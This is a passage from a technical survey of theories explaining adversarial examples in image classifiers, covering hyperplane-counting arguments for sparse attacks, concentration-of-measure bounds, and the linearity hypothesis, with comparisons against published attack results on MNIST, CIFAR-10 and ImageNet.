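If two inputs may change, the attacker can use any combination ug + vh of two columns g and h. As the direction (u, v) turns through a full circle, each row of the combination changes sign exactly twice, at opposite directions. With m rows, this gives 2m different sign lists, or 40 for twenty hyperplanes. A classifier with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of columns, which together produce n(n − 1)m sign lists, counting repeats. This number reaches 2^m when n is about √(2^m/m), which is 229 for m = 20. Letting a second input change thus reduces the number of inputs needed from a million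 to between 230 and 250, fewer than the 784 in even a small image such as an MNIST digit.

If every pair of columns covered sign lists independently, 250 inputs would cover about 70% of all the lists. When Shamir and colleagues tried a random matrix, the inputs covered only about 35%, because pairs that share a column produce many of the same lists. Mixing a little of any other column into a given column flips just one of its twenty signs at first, so the 249 pairs containing that column keep producing the same few lists. Because of this overlap, they could not prove the estimate for two inputs. They still consider the estimate an excellent approximation, since coverage climbed rapidly towards 100% as they added inputs beyond 250.

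For k inputs, the same reasoning gives a general estimate. The combinations of k columns produce 2·Σ C(m − 1, d) sign lists, where d runs from 0 to k − 1 and C(m − 1, d) is the number of ways to choose d things out of m − 1. That is roughly m^(k−1). There are roughly n^k ways to choose the columns. Requiring the product to exceed 2^m gives

n > 2^(m/k) / m^((k−1)/k)

This again assumes that different choices of columns cover the lists independently. The rounding also leaves out constant factors that matter when n is small. For m = 20 and k = 3, the formula gives 14 inputs, while an exact count of the lists, still assuming independence, gives 27. The formula is best used as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

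The calculation makes the flat-map picture, in which a distant region lies behind all the regions in between, much less convincing. With 250 inputs, 31,125 planes pass through the starting point, one for each pair of inputs. Each plane is an ordinary flat map, and far from the starting point it contains only 40 of the million cells. But the planes mostly contain different cells, and the attacker needs only one plane that contains the target.

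### From hyperplanes to a network

Shamir and colleagues use a different argument for neural networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network is linear. The input space is therefore divided into a huge number of pieces, and on each piece the m class scores are a linear function of the image.

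On a single piece, setting all m scores to chosen values is an ordinary system of m equations, and m adjustable inputs supply enough unknowns to solve it. The solution will usually lie outside the piece, however, where other equations apply. Shamir and colleagues therefore approach it in steps:

1. Take the source image x and any image y to which the network gives the target label. The two may differ in every value.
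2. Move in a straight line from x to y and record the m scores along the way. The record is a path made of straight segments, which leads from the scores of x to the scores of y.
3. Return to x, choose any m input values and freeze all the others.
4. Find the m × m matrix that connects the free inputs to the scores on the current piece, and invert it. The inverse converts a desired change in the scores into a change in the free inputs.
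5. Move the free inputs so that the scores follow the recorded path, until a unit switches or the path bends.
6. Repeat from step 4 until the scores equal those of y.

The final image z differs from x in at most m values, yet the network gives it exactly the same scores as y. A targeted attack requires less, since only the target class has to score highest. Using the recorded path lets the procedure avoid combinations of scores that the network cannot produce for any image.

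The procedure may take thousands of steps and move the same inputs back and forth many times. These repeated changes don't increase the L0 distance, which counts each changed input only once. The network's output depends only on z, not on the intermediate images.

The argument fails in L2, the Euclidean distance, because nothing in the construction limits the total change. Each step can move the free inputs further from where they started, and a very large number of tiny steps can add up to a very large change. Shamir and colleagues state that their reasoning does not apply to L2 or any other norm, and they list an L2 version as an open question. Their explanation therefore does not cover most of the measurements so far, in which the attacker alters nearly every value by an amount too small to see.

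### How the procedure can fail

The procedure can get stuck at a boundary between two pieces. When the free inputs cross the point where some unit switches, the network follows a different linear map, and under that map the procedure may have to move them back across the boundary. There the old map applies again, and the procedure moves them forward. Shamir and colleagues call this a reflection.

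The remedy is to let one more input vary, so that m + 1 inputs control m scores. The input settings that produce the desired scores then form a line instead of a single point. Unless this line is parallel to the boundary, part of it lies on the far side. The attacker picks a random point on that part and moves toward it, which keeps the movement in the region where the new map applies. The predicted number of inputs is therefore m + 1 rather than m.

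Step 4 also fails if the matrix has no inverse. Shamir and colleagues dismiss this case because a random matrix of real numbers is invertible with probability 1, and a network has only finitely many pieces. But the matrices of a ReLU network are not random in this sense. If fewer than m units in some layer are active on a piece, and all the information passes through that layer, the matrix has no inverse whatever the weights are. For example, suppose one of the scores is the sum of two ReLU outputs, one of which depends on the free inputs and the other on the frozen ones. The free inputs can never push the score below the contribution of the frozen ones, so they cannot reach the score for y if it is lower. Large networks have many other routes from input to score, so such cases may be rare, but the argument doesn't exclude them.

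Finally, the procedure might run forever. Shamir and colleagues show that it cannot follow an infinitely long path through the input space. There are finitely many linear maps, all invertible by assumption, so a path of finite length in the space of scores corresponds to a path of finite length in the input space. But they cannot rule out a sinkhole, a point that the inputs approach in ever smaller steps without getting past it. In practice, the attacker can stop a run that makes too little progress and use the random choice provided by the extra input to try another route. Shamir and colleagues also leave open whether some route always avoids the sinkholes. The number m + 1 is therefore a well-motivated expectation about typical networks, and they do not present it as a theorem.

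### Eleven pixels on MNIST

Shamir and colleagues tested the procedure on a small network for MNIST digits, with a single hidden layer of 256 ReLUs, that classified 95.72% of the test images correctly. With ten classes, the predicted number of pixels is 11, so they chose the 11 pixels whose brightness varied most across the training images. They started 1,000 randomised runs at a time and abandoned any run that strayed from the path or exceeded 2,000 steps.

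Many runs failed, but enough succeeded to make the network classify a 7 as each of the nine other digits by changing the same 11 pixels in different ways. In the attack from 7 to 3, the network's score for 7 fell from 11.98 to 4.52, and its score for 3 rose from 2.37 to 18.69. All ten scores then matched those of the chosen image of a 3 to two decimal places. With only 10 pixels, the procedure found no adversarial examples.

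The step from 10 to 11 occurs where the theory predicts, but it reflects this procedure more than targeted attacks in general. Shamir and colleagues wanted to reproduce ten scores exactly. An attacker who only wants the label "3" needs the score for 3 to exceed the other nine, by any margin. Many combinations of scores satisfy this, so fewer pixels could be enough. Even reproducing every probability exactly takes only nine conditions, because adding the same amount to all ten scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

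However, the 11 pixels could take any value, including values darker than black or brighter than white. An attacker who has to stay within the valid range gets a limited effect from each pixel and may need to change more of them. Shamir and colleagues suggest changing more inputs by smaller amounts, but do not work out how many more would be needed. A single small network on the simplest of the usual datasets also provides little evidence about whether the number of pixels follows m, which has to be tested on networks with more classes.

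### Sparse attacks on real images

The prediction can be compared with the results of sparse attacks, which change as few values as possible. These attacks keep every value within the valid range and choose the best pixels for each image, whereas the construction for networks works with an arbitrary set. The predicted number is 11 values (about four colour pixels) for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 1,001 values (about 334 pixels) for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

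The best-known sparse attack, described in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), changes a single pixel, which is enough in some cases. It searches by differential evolution, which needs only the network's output probabilities. Each candidate is five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The search starts from several hundred random candidates, combines them into new ones, and keeps a new candidate whenever it does better than the one it would replace.

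On the standard CIFAR-10 test images, changing one pixel produced the chosen label in 3.6% to 6.0% of attempts, depending on the network, and some wrong label for 23% to 35% of the images. On a noisier version of the test set from the competition site Kaggle, the rates were 17% to 23% for chosen labels and 64% to 73% for any wrong label. In this version, Su and colleagues also found a dog image whose label they could change to any of the other nine classes by altering one pixel, which is three values, well below 11. Such images were rare, though, and success depended heavily on the target class. Cat images were easily relabeled as dogs but hardly ever as automobiles. On ImageNet, changing one pixel changed AlexNet's label for 16% of 150 photographs, but Su and colleagues did not try to choose the new label.

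Later attacks almost never fail, so we can measure how many values they need to change. The attack in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which is a fair test of a claim about any target. The number of changed values, L0, has no useful slope because a value counts as changed however small the change is. The attack therefore replaces the count with a smooth curve that gives each value a score between 0 and 1, and makes the curve steeper in stages until it is almost a count. At the end, it rounds the image to the usual 256 brightness levels. The table compares the number of changed values with the prediction.

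| Network | Predicted (m + 1) | Any wrong label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 11 | 14 | 35 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 1,001 | 141 | 691 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 1,001 | 165 | 631 |

(The figures for the vision transformer come from an older attack that Heshmati and colleagues ran for comparison. Their own needed 371 and 899 values there.)

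On CIFAR-10, reaching the hardest target class takes changes to about three times as many values as predicted, and on ImageNet about two thirds as many. This is quite close for an argument that ignores the training data, the weights and the limits on pixel values. However, the number of changed values does not rise in proportion to the number of classes. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, but the attacks changed only about twenty times as many values.

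The agreement also depends on whether one counts pixels or values. When Heshmati and colleagues minimised the number of pixels instead, the ResNet-152 attack changed fewer pixels (396 instead of 596) but more values (1,160 instead of 691). For targets picked at random, the prediction for ImageNet is much too high. *Sparse-RS* (2020) reports tests on 500 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target. With a limit of 150 values, less than a sixth of the predicted number, the best attack reached the target for 92.8% of the images on a VGG network and 94.2% on a ResNet. A random search that used only the network's outputs did nearly as well on the VGG network, at 90.8%. With a limit of 150 whole pixels, the same search succeeded for 98.2% of the images on the VGG network and 95.6% on the ResNet.

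Carlini and Wagner had earlier changed an average of 410 pixels (up to 1,230 values) to reach a random ImageNet target, which had seemed to support the theory much better. Their search method was evidently responsible for many of those changes. Better searches may lower the newer figures too.

The ImageNet result probably falls so far below the prediction because most of the thousand classes don't affect the attack. For a photograph of a cat, the scores for "container ship" and hundreds of other labels start far below the top and stay there, so the attacker only has to deal with the source class and a few serious rivals. The procedure of Shamir and colleagues solves an equation for every one of the thousand scores, so it counts many conditions that a real attack can ignore. On CIFAR-10, the limits on pixel values probably outweigh this effect. The theory allows for just 11 values there, and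 a few pixels within the normal range may not influence the scores enough.

Untargeted attacks change so few values that the number of classes can hardly determine how many they need. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) use another smooth substitute for the count and, at every step, undo all changes below a threshold. They raise the threshold while the image still fools the network and lower it when it doesn't. On standard networks, the median was 5 changed values for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ImageNet median is somewhat low because they count images that the network already gets wrong, almost a quarter of the photographs, as needing no change, but five is still far below ImageNet's thousand classes.

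The newest sparse attack confirms that changing a few pixels is usually enough to cause an error. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) keeps the number of changed pixels fixed and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. It uses the gradient to propose swaps and accepts a swap only if it brings the image closer to a wrong label. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, 6.0% of the test images kept their correct label when the attack could change five pixels, and 0.1% when it could change ten. On a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, the figures were 17.2% for 20 pixels, 3.3% for 50 and 0.9% for 100.

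*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also helps to explain why Shamir and colleagues have to recalculate their linear map so often. It compares the effect that the gradient predicts for changing one more pixel with the actual effect. On images that had so far resisted the attack, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, −0.09 on the standard CIFAR-10 network and −0.21 on the ResNet-50. Changing a pixel from one extreme to the other moves the image far beyond the piece on which the current linear map holds. A sparse attack therefore has to search through many linear pieces, and solving the equations of the first piece would not be enough.

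Shamir and colleagues' count gives a reason why changing a small set of input values can produce any label, even though the flat map makes this seem implausible. It is less convincing as a formula for how many values an attack must change. These experiments don't isolate the effect of the number of classes, because ImageNet photographs are also much larger than CIFAR-10 pictures and the networks differ. A direct test would train the same network on the same photographs with 10, 100 and 1,000 labels and measure how many values a targeted attack must change in each case.

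## Second view: in many dimensions every large region is close

The count by Shamir and colleagues applies when an attacker changes a few values by any amount. A second explanation applies when the attacker may change every value but tries to keep the Euclidean length of the change small. It requires knowing only how much of the input space the network assigns to each class. The rest follows from concentration of measure, a property of volume in high-dimensional spaces.

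### Widening half a cube

All images with n values between 0 and 1 form a cube with n dimensions and sides of length 1. Take any region that fills at least half of this cube, whether in one piece or in a million, and widen it by adding every point within a Euclidean distance ε. The widened region leaves out at most

exp(−πε²)

of the cube's volume. This is 4.3% for ε = 1 and about 3.5 in a million for ε = 2. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, so the same distances work for a thumbnail and a large photograph.

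This is unsurprising in three dimensions, where the longest diagonal of the cube is only 1.73. In n dimensions the diagonal has length √n, which is 693 for a colour image of 400 × 400 pixels, and two random points in that cube are typically about 283 apart. A distance of 2 is tiny by comparison. Spread over all 480,000 values, it is a root mean square change of 0.7 brightness levels out of 255. At 64 × 64 pixels, the same distance is a change of 4.6 levels.

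A simple case shows why the distance stays small. Suppose the region contains all images whose average value is below one half. In a random image, high and low values largely cancel, so the sum of all n values typically differs from n/2 by only √(n/12). Shifting each value by 1/√(12n) makes up this difference. The shift has a Euclidean length of 1/√12, or about 0.29, for any n. The theorem extends this result, with a slightly weaker bound, to regions of any shape that contain half of all images.

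### The untargeted results

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial problem in which the correct answer is known for every possible input. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere a point is on. After training on 50 million points, a ReLU network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones.

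The researchers then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns the point to its sphere after every step, so that its true class never changes. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors an average of 0.18 away. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues explain this with concentration of measure on the sphere. If the network misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

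Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. To keep its errors as far away as possible, a network would have to gather them all in one cap around a pole. In 500 dimensions, though, a cap with 1% of the surface begins only about 0.10 above the equator, and nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. Even with one error in 10 million points, the average distance could not exceed about 0.23. Networks of three different designs came close to the limit, at least while their error rates were high enough to measure.

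The theorem applies only to networks that make errors. A simpler network with quadratic units, trained on unlimited data, learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. The limit is also far from tight on MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contains 1% of the digits and lies 6.59 away on average, while the errors of an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate were at a distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow errors about five times as far away, so something else must bring them close.

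Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derived a result that applies even to perfect classifiers. Take a class c whose region fills at most half the cube. All the other regions together fill at least half, so widening them by ε leaves very few points out. Only these are safe from an attack of size ε. How many images of class c can be among them depends on U_c, the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. Images spread evenly over the whole cube would have a density of 1, and the more tightly a class is packed, the higher U_c becomes. The share of the class at safe points is at most U_c times their volume. So a random image of class c is already misclassified or has an adversarial example within distance ε with probability at least

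1 − U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identify as a typo.)

Suppose the images of a class evenly fill one millionth of the cube, so U_c is one million. The formula then implies that about 3 in 100 million of these images are safe from a change of size ε = 3. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of that size has a root mean square of two brightness levels.

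The guarantee is much weaker in the other norms. For L-infinity, Shafahi and colleagues get the same formula, but at the usual budget of ε = 8/255 the bound falls below zero and so guarantees nothing. For L0, guaranteeing success on 99% of images from an evenly spread class would require changing about 890 values in a 224 × 224 photograph. Cinà and colleagues needed to change a median of five, so sparse attacks must exploit something more specific than volume.

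### From any wrong label to a chosen one

Shafahi and colleagues show that a point lies close to the set of points outside its own region, but Shamir and colleagues object that those points could all belong to a single class. They also object that the argument has to assume each class fills a large part of the space, and that natural images may be a tiny fraction of their region and sit at its centre, far from any boundary.

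In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues answered the objection about neighbouring classes with a theorem on targeted attacks. Concentration of measure starts from a region with half the volume, but the target region may be much smaller, so they widen it twice. Let V₀ be a lower bound on the share of the cube that each class fills.

1. Widen the target region by ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π). It now fills at least half the cube. If it did not, the remaining points would fill more than half, and widening them by ε₀ would leave out at most exp(−πε₀²), which equals V₀. But the original target region is further than ε₀ from all of these points, so it would be left out entirely, and it is at least as large as V₀. (Strictly, ε₀ has to be a hair larger to produce a contradiction.)
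2. Widen the result by ε. Since it started with at least half the volume, it now leaves out at most exp(−πε²) of the cube.

Almost every point of the cube therefore lies within ε + ε₀ of the target region, wherever that region is and whatever its shape. Because this holds for each class, nearly every point is also this close to all the classes at once, whereas such points are rare on a flat map. With a thousand classes of equal size, ε₀ is 1.48. If ε = 2, at least 99.6% of the cube lies within 3.48 of every one of the thousand regions. For a 224 × 224 photograph, that distance is a root mean square change of 2.3 levels.

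However, most of these points look like static. The theorem's bound for images of class i again comes from multiplying the volume left out by U_i, the highest density of the class. With probability at least 1 − U_i · exp(−πε²), a random image of class i either already has the target label or can get it with a change of length ε + ε₀.

The extra cost is easiest to read as a mean squared error. Let γ = ε²/n be the MSE that the untargeted argument allows. The targeted attack is allowed (ε + ε₀)²/n, which is γ times the overhead factor

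(1 + √( ln(1/V₀) / (πnγ) ))²

Here n is the number of input values, V₀ the smallest share of the cube that any class fills, and ln the natural logarithm.

Take 15 classes of equal size, so that V₀ = 1/15 and ε₀ is about 0.93, and let γ be 0.0001, a root mean square change of 2.55 levels. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, which gives nγ = 1.23 and ε = 1.11. The overhead factor is then (1 + 0.93/1.11)², or about 3.4. A 400 × 400 image has 480,000 values, so ε is 6.93 and the factor falls to about 1.3. The overhead shrinks because ε₀ stays the same while a fixed MSE allows a longer and longer ε as images grow. (The last line of the published proof puts an extra 2 in front of the square root. That bound is also valid but looser, and gives 7.2 and 1.6.)

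Shafahi and colleagues had already proved a widening inequality for regions of any volume, though they used it only for untargeted attacks. Their inequality gives a shorter ε₀ of 0.60 for 15 equal classes and overheads of about 2.4 and 1.2.

In this account, the number of classes has little effect. Going from a thousand equal classes to a million raises ε₀ only from 1.48 to 2.10, whereas by Shamir and colleagues' count, the number of changed values would have to grow a thousandfold. The two predictions concern different norms, so both could be right.

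The example resembles the VegSeed measurements, where 15 classes gave ratios of 3.8 at the lowest resolution and 2.3 at the highest. This does not confirm the theorem, because the resemblance depends on the value chosen for γ. With the untargeted MSE measured at each resolution, the factors would be 1.8 and 1.4. The theorem also compares two distances that are guaranteed to suffice, while the experiment compares distances that attacks needed. A guaranteed distance can be far from the distance an attack needs, and the guarantee does not hold if the assumptions about density and volume fail.

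### How tightly a class may be packed

Both theorems are useful only if the highest density of a class stays moderate as images get larger. A class can fail this condition just by having a limited range of values. Suppose its images are spread evenly over all images whose values lie between 0.25 and 0.75. Halving the range of each of the n values divides the volume by 2ⁿ, so the density is 2ⁿ. The bound then gives no guarantee until the MSE exceeds ln(2)/π, or 0.22. This is a root mean square change of 120 levels, which would ruin any picture.

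Photographs are much more tightly packed than this, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues themselves conclude from measurements on their image classes that the theory cannot settle the matter. If natural images lie on a thin surface within the cube, the density is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the surface by adding a little random noise to every pixel before the attack. This makes the density finite, but it still grows exponentially with the number of values.

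Shafahi and colleagues also give an example in which more dimensions make no difference. If every pixel of an MNIST digit is replaced with a block of b × b identical pixels, the number of dimensions grows by a factor of b², but the L2 distance at which every possible classifier becomes vulnerable grows only by a factor of b, so the MSE stays the same. The digits become more tightly packed, which exactly cancels the effect of the extra dimensions. In the experiments, adversarially trained networks followed this rule closely. Normally trained networks became easier to fool as the digits grew, which they attribute to a weakness of the training.

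Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs. The images have almost the same number of values (3,136 and 3,072), and both datasets have ten classes, yet the photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The researchers suggest that photographs are more varied and therefore less tightly packed. They regard this complexity, rather than dimension, as the main reason for the difference.

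### How networks label noise

The targeted theorem also assumes that every class fills at least a fixed share V₀ of the cube, however large the images become. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues defend this by arguing that the average share of m classes is 1/m, and that an accurate classifier must give each class a reasonable portion of the space. The second claim is doubtful, because accuracy on natural images only requires correct labels where natural images are, and they may occupy a vanishingly small part of the cube.

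We can estimate each class's share of the cube by showing a network random noise. An image whose values are all drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is a random point in the cube, so a class's share is the fraction of such images that get its label. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) uses this relationship to argue that any class with a large share contains many noise-like images, and adds that at most one class can fill more than half the space.

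In practice, one class often fills nearly all of the input space. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, gave 1,000 noise images to each of four ImageNet networks. BN-Inception labelled 99.3% of them "chain mail", VGG16 labelled 98.9% "doormat", DenseNet121 labelled 93.6% "prayer rug" and ResNet50 labelled 78.8% "window screen". These are all objects with a fine, regular texture.

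In *What do CNN neurons learn*, Dai (2020) found that a CIFAR-10 network labelled nearly all noise "bird". The result was the same after retraining from new random weights and with a different architecture, so it probably comes from the data. Dai checked whether the network's constant bias terms were the cause, but the one for "bird" was not the highest. Similarly, in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), AlexNet and GoogLeNet labelled all photographs with strong added noise "bottle", and the preferred labels did not simply reflect how common each category was in the training data.

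*White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (Borji and Lin, 2019) tested MNIST classifiers on a million noise images. A convolutional network labelled most of them "8", and two networks of other types labelled none of them "1".

Some of these tests used Gaussian noise, whose values cluster around an average, so their results only approximate each class's share of the cube. Still, real networks clearly don't divide the cube equally among classes. For VGG16, the volume argument alone implies that nearly every point of the cube is close to the doormat region, which is what Shamir and colleagues objected to. A dominant class also resembles one of the escape routes that Shafahi and colleagues describe, in which a classifier may answer "don't know" and all the meaningful regions could be very small.

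The theorem still works when the shares are very unequal, though, because ε₀ depends only on the square root of a logarithm. The table shows the extra distance for the smallest class, as a length and as a root mean square change in brightness levels.

| Smallest share V₀ | Extra distance ε₀ | Levels at 64 × 64 | Levels at 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | 0.93 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.48 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
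| 10⁻⁶ | 2.10 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 8.56 | 20 | 3.2 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 27.1 | 62 | 10 |

In a large image, a class could fill as little as 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the cube and the attacker would still need only about three extra levels of change. The argument fails if the share shrinks exponentially with the number of values. With a share of 2⁻ⁿ, for example, ε₀ grows in proportion to √n, and the extra change stays at 120 levels at every resolution. Noise tests can't distinguish these cases. If the classifier labels none of a million noise images "1", that class's share could be 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

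Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, used a search instead of random sampling. They started from a training image of another class, chose a random flat slice through it with d dimensions, and searched the slice for a point where the network gave the target class at least 50% probability. The value of d at which the search starts to succeed shows how far the target region extends. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random line through a point will often hit a large sheet but almost never a thread. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 dimensions, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for all ten classes.

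So regions that almost no noise image falls into can still extend in many directions. This counts against the idea that they are small and isolated, surrounded by "bird", but it does not show that they fill the share of the space that the theorem requires. A flat sheet, for example, extends in every direction but one and has no volume. The search also had no limit on distance, so the points it found may lie far from the starting image.

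The size of the regions also depended on training. The search needed slices with more dimensions to succeed on networks trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10 or on shuffled labels. All of these networks take inputs with 3,072 dimensions, so the number of input dimensions alone cannot determine how widely a class region extends.

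## Third view: many tiny changes add up along the gradient

Volume arguments suggest that every large class region is near, but they don't show which direction it lies in. Montanari and Wu (2022) note in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that these arguments explain why adversarial examples are common, but not why a simple search finds them so easily.

An older explanation starts from the gradient that the search follows. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear score is a sum with one small term per input value, so an attacker can change the total a lot by pushing every term slightly in the same direction. This explanation needs no assumption about how images are distributed or how much of the space each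 class fills.

### A gap divided by a gradient

Suppose each logit is linear, Z_i(x) = w_i·x + b_i, and the source class s leads the target class t by a gap g = Z_s(x) − Z_t(x). A perturbation δ reduces this gap by (w_t − w_s)·δ, so the target draws level when (w_t − w_s)·δ = g. To do this with the smallest L2 length, the attacker moves the image along w_t − w_s itself. To keep the largest single change as small as possible, the attacker moves every value by the same amount, up where the weight difference is positive and down where it is negative. The smallest changes are

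‖δ‖₂ = g / ‖w_t − w_s‖₂  and  ‖δ‖_∞ = g / ‖w_t − w_s‖₁

where the L1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

As an example, take a gap of 10 and let every entry of w_t − w_s be either +0.01 or −0.01.

| Input values | L1 norm of the weight difference | Change to each value | Levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST) | 7.84 | 1.28 | 325 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 30.7 | 0.33 | 83 |
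| 150,528 (224 × 224, colour) | 1,505 | 0.0066 | 1.7 |

Changing each value by less than two levels closes the gap in the large photograph. In the MNIST digit, each value would have to change by more than the whole range from black to white, so the attack is impossible.

The sign of each change has to match the sign of its weight. If the attacker changes each of the 150,528 values by 0.0066 in a random direction, the terms mostly cancel and the gap typically shifts by only about 0.026 instead of 10. The classifier responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights, even though the visible picture is much stronger. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in pictures.

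With more than two classes, the target must outscore all the others as well as the source. Suppose the weight vectors of all classes are equally long and at right angles to one another. Moving the input along w_t then raises the target's score and leaves the others unchanged, so the target overtakes every class once its score has risen by g. This change is √2 times as long as the shortest one that closes the gap to the source class, however many classes there are. The right angles are an idealisation. In a real classifier, raising the score for "lynx" probably also raises the score for "cat", and the attacker has to compensate.

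### How linear real networks are

A ReLU network is exactly linear on each piece of its input space. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that other common designs also stay close to linear, because that makes them easier to train. They tested the idea with the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as linear around the image and uses the whole budget ε in one untargeted PGD step. For a linear classifier with two classes, this step is the most damaging change for its size. A linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which the step raised to 99% with ε = 0.25. The same step fooled a deeper MNIST network on 89.4% of the test digits. These changes of 64 brightness levels per pixel were easy to see, but on ImageNet an ε of 0.007 was enough to change GoogLeNet's label for the photograph in their paper.

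"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also traced the ten logits of an MNIST network along the attack direction. The logits followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the early guess that adversarial inputs are scattered like the rational numbers among the reals, and it suggests that the direction of the change matters more than the exact point it reaches.

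In an early targeted test in the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise and took one gradient step that raised the probability of a chosen CIFAR-10 class. On average, 75.3% of the steps produced that class, from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They warned that with more classes, the step could accidentally raise the probability of a different one. Carlini and Wagner's tests on ImageNet photographs showed that a single step almost never reaches a random target, though the iterated version nearly always does. The gradient at the original image is therefore a useful guide, but a targeted attack usually has to recompute it as the image changes.

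*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested a strict version of the linear account, in which an image and its adversarial example lie on the same linear piece. The two lay on different pieces, and the network was less linear in the attack direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption.

Crossing from one linear piece to another does rule out the strict version of this view, in which the gradient is constant along the path. But the distance formula only needs the gradient to stay roughly the same, and the path can cross many pieces while the gradient changes little. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026), which measures how far the linear approximation holds in trained image encoders, makes this point about neighbouring pieces.

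Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much the gradient changes as an image moves, using two adversarially trained networks, one for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet. They moved each image in 100 small steps and compared the gradients. The gradient hardly changed in random directions. Each step in the attack direction also changed it very little, but these changes accumulated. The average total was about the same on both datasets, although ImageNet pictures have almost 50 times as many values. The theoretical definition of near-linearity requires the relative change to shrink as the number of input values grows, and this result only shows that the change doesn't grow. Ordinary networks may also be less linear than these two, since earlier work found that making a network more linear makes it more robust.

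### The objection from image size

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the linear argument leaves out how the ordinary image's score, w·x, changes with image size. The effect of the attack, w·δ, grows in proportion to the number of values n, but so does w·x if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. Their ratio then stays constant, so a large image is no easier to attack than a small one.

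They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size. Getting 99% of the digits misclassified required an L2 change of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. The root mean square change per pixel was about 42 levels for the small digits and 40 for the large ones, so having more than fifty times as many pixels barely reduced the change needed in each.

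The same objection applies to the worked example because it kept the gap at 10 for every image size. The next table again starts from a gap of 10 at 784 values and shows what happens at 150,528 values if the gap grows with image size.

| How the gap grows | Gap at 150,528 values | Change to each value | Levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10 | 0.0066 | 1.7 |
| In proportion to √n | 139 | 0.092 | 23 |
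| In proportion to n | 1,920 | 1.28 | 325 |

Tanay and Griffin's argument corresponds to the last row and requires the image to match the weights as closely at high resolution as at low resolution, which is true of enlarged digits and a linear classifier. If the weights are unrelated to the image, as in the case Montanari and Wu describe, many terms in w·x cancel and the score grows only with √n. For most images of length √n, the score is about as large as the length of the weight vector, and a step of length 1 along that vector changes the score by just as much. The step that flips the sign therefore gets smaller relative to the image as n grows.

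Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derive the √n rate for deep networks in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. The usual initialization draws weights with a typical size proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the scores equally large at every resolution. Goodfellow and colleagues did not account for this, so they predicted that the effect of an attack would grow in proportion to n. With the correction, going from 784 to 150,528 input values makes the required change per value about 14 times smaller, rather than 192 times.

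To test whether this still held after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 × 32 to up to 256 × 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks at each size. The average L1 norm of the gradient still grew with √n, and the networks became easier to fool, while their accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed the same. Strong adversarial training removed the effect of image size on vulnerability. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier, by contrast, had not become more vulnerable when the images were enlarged.

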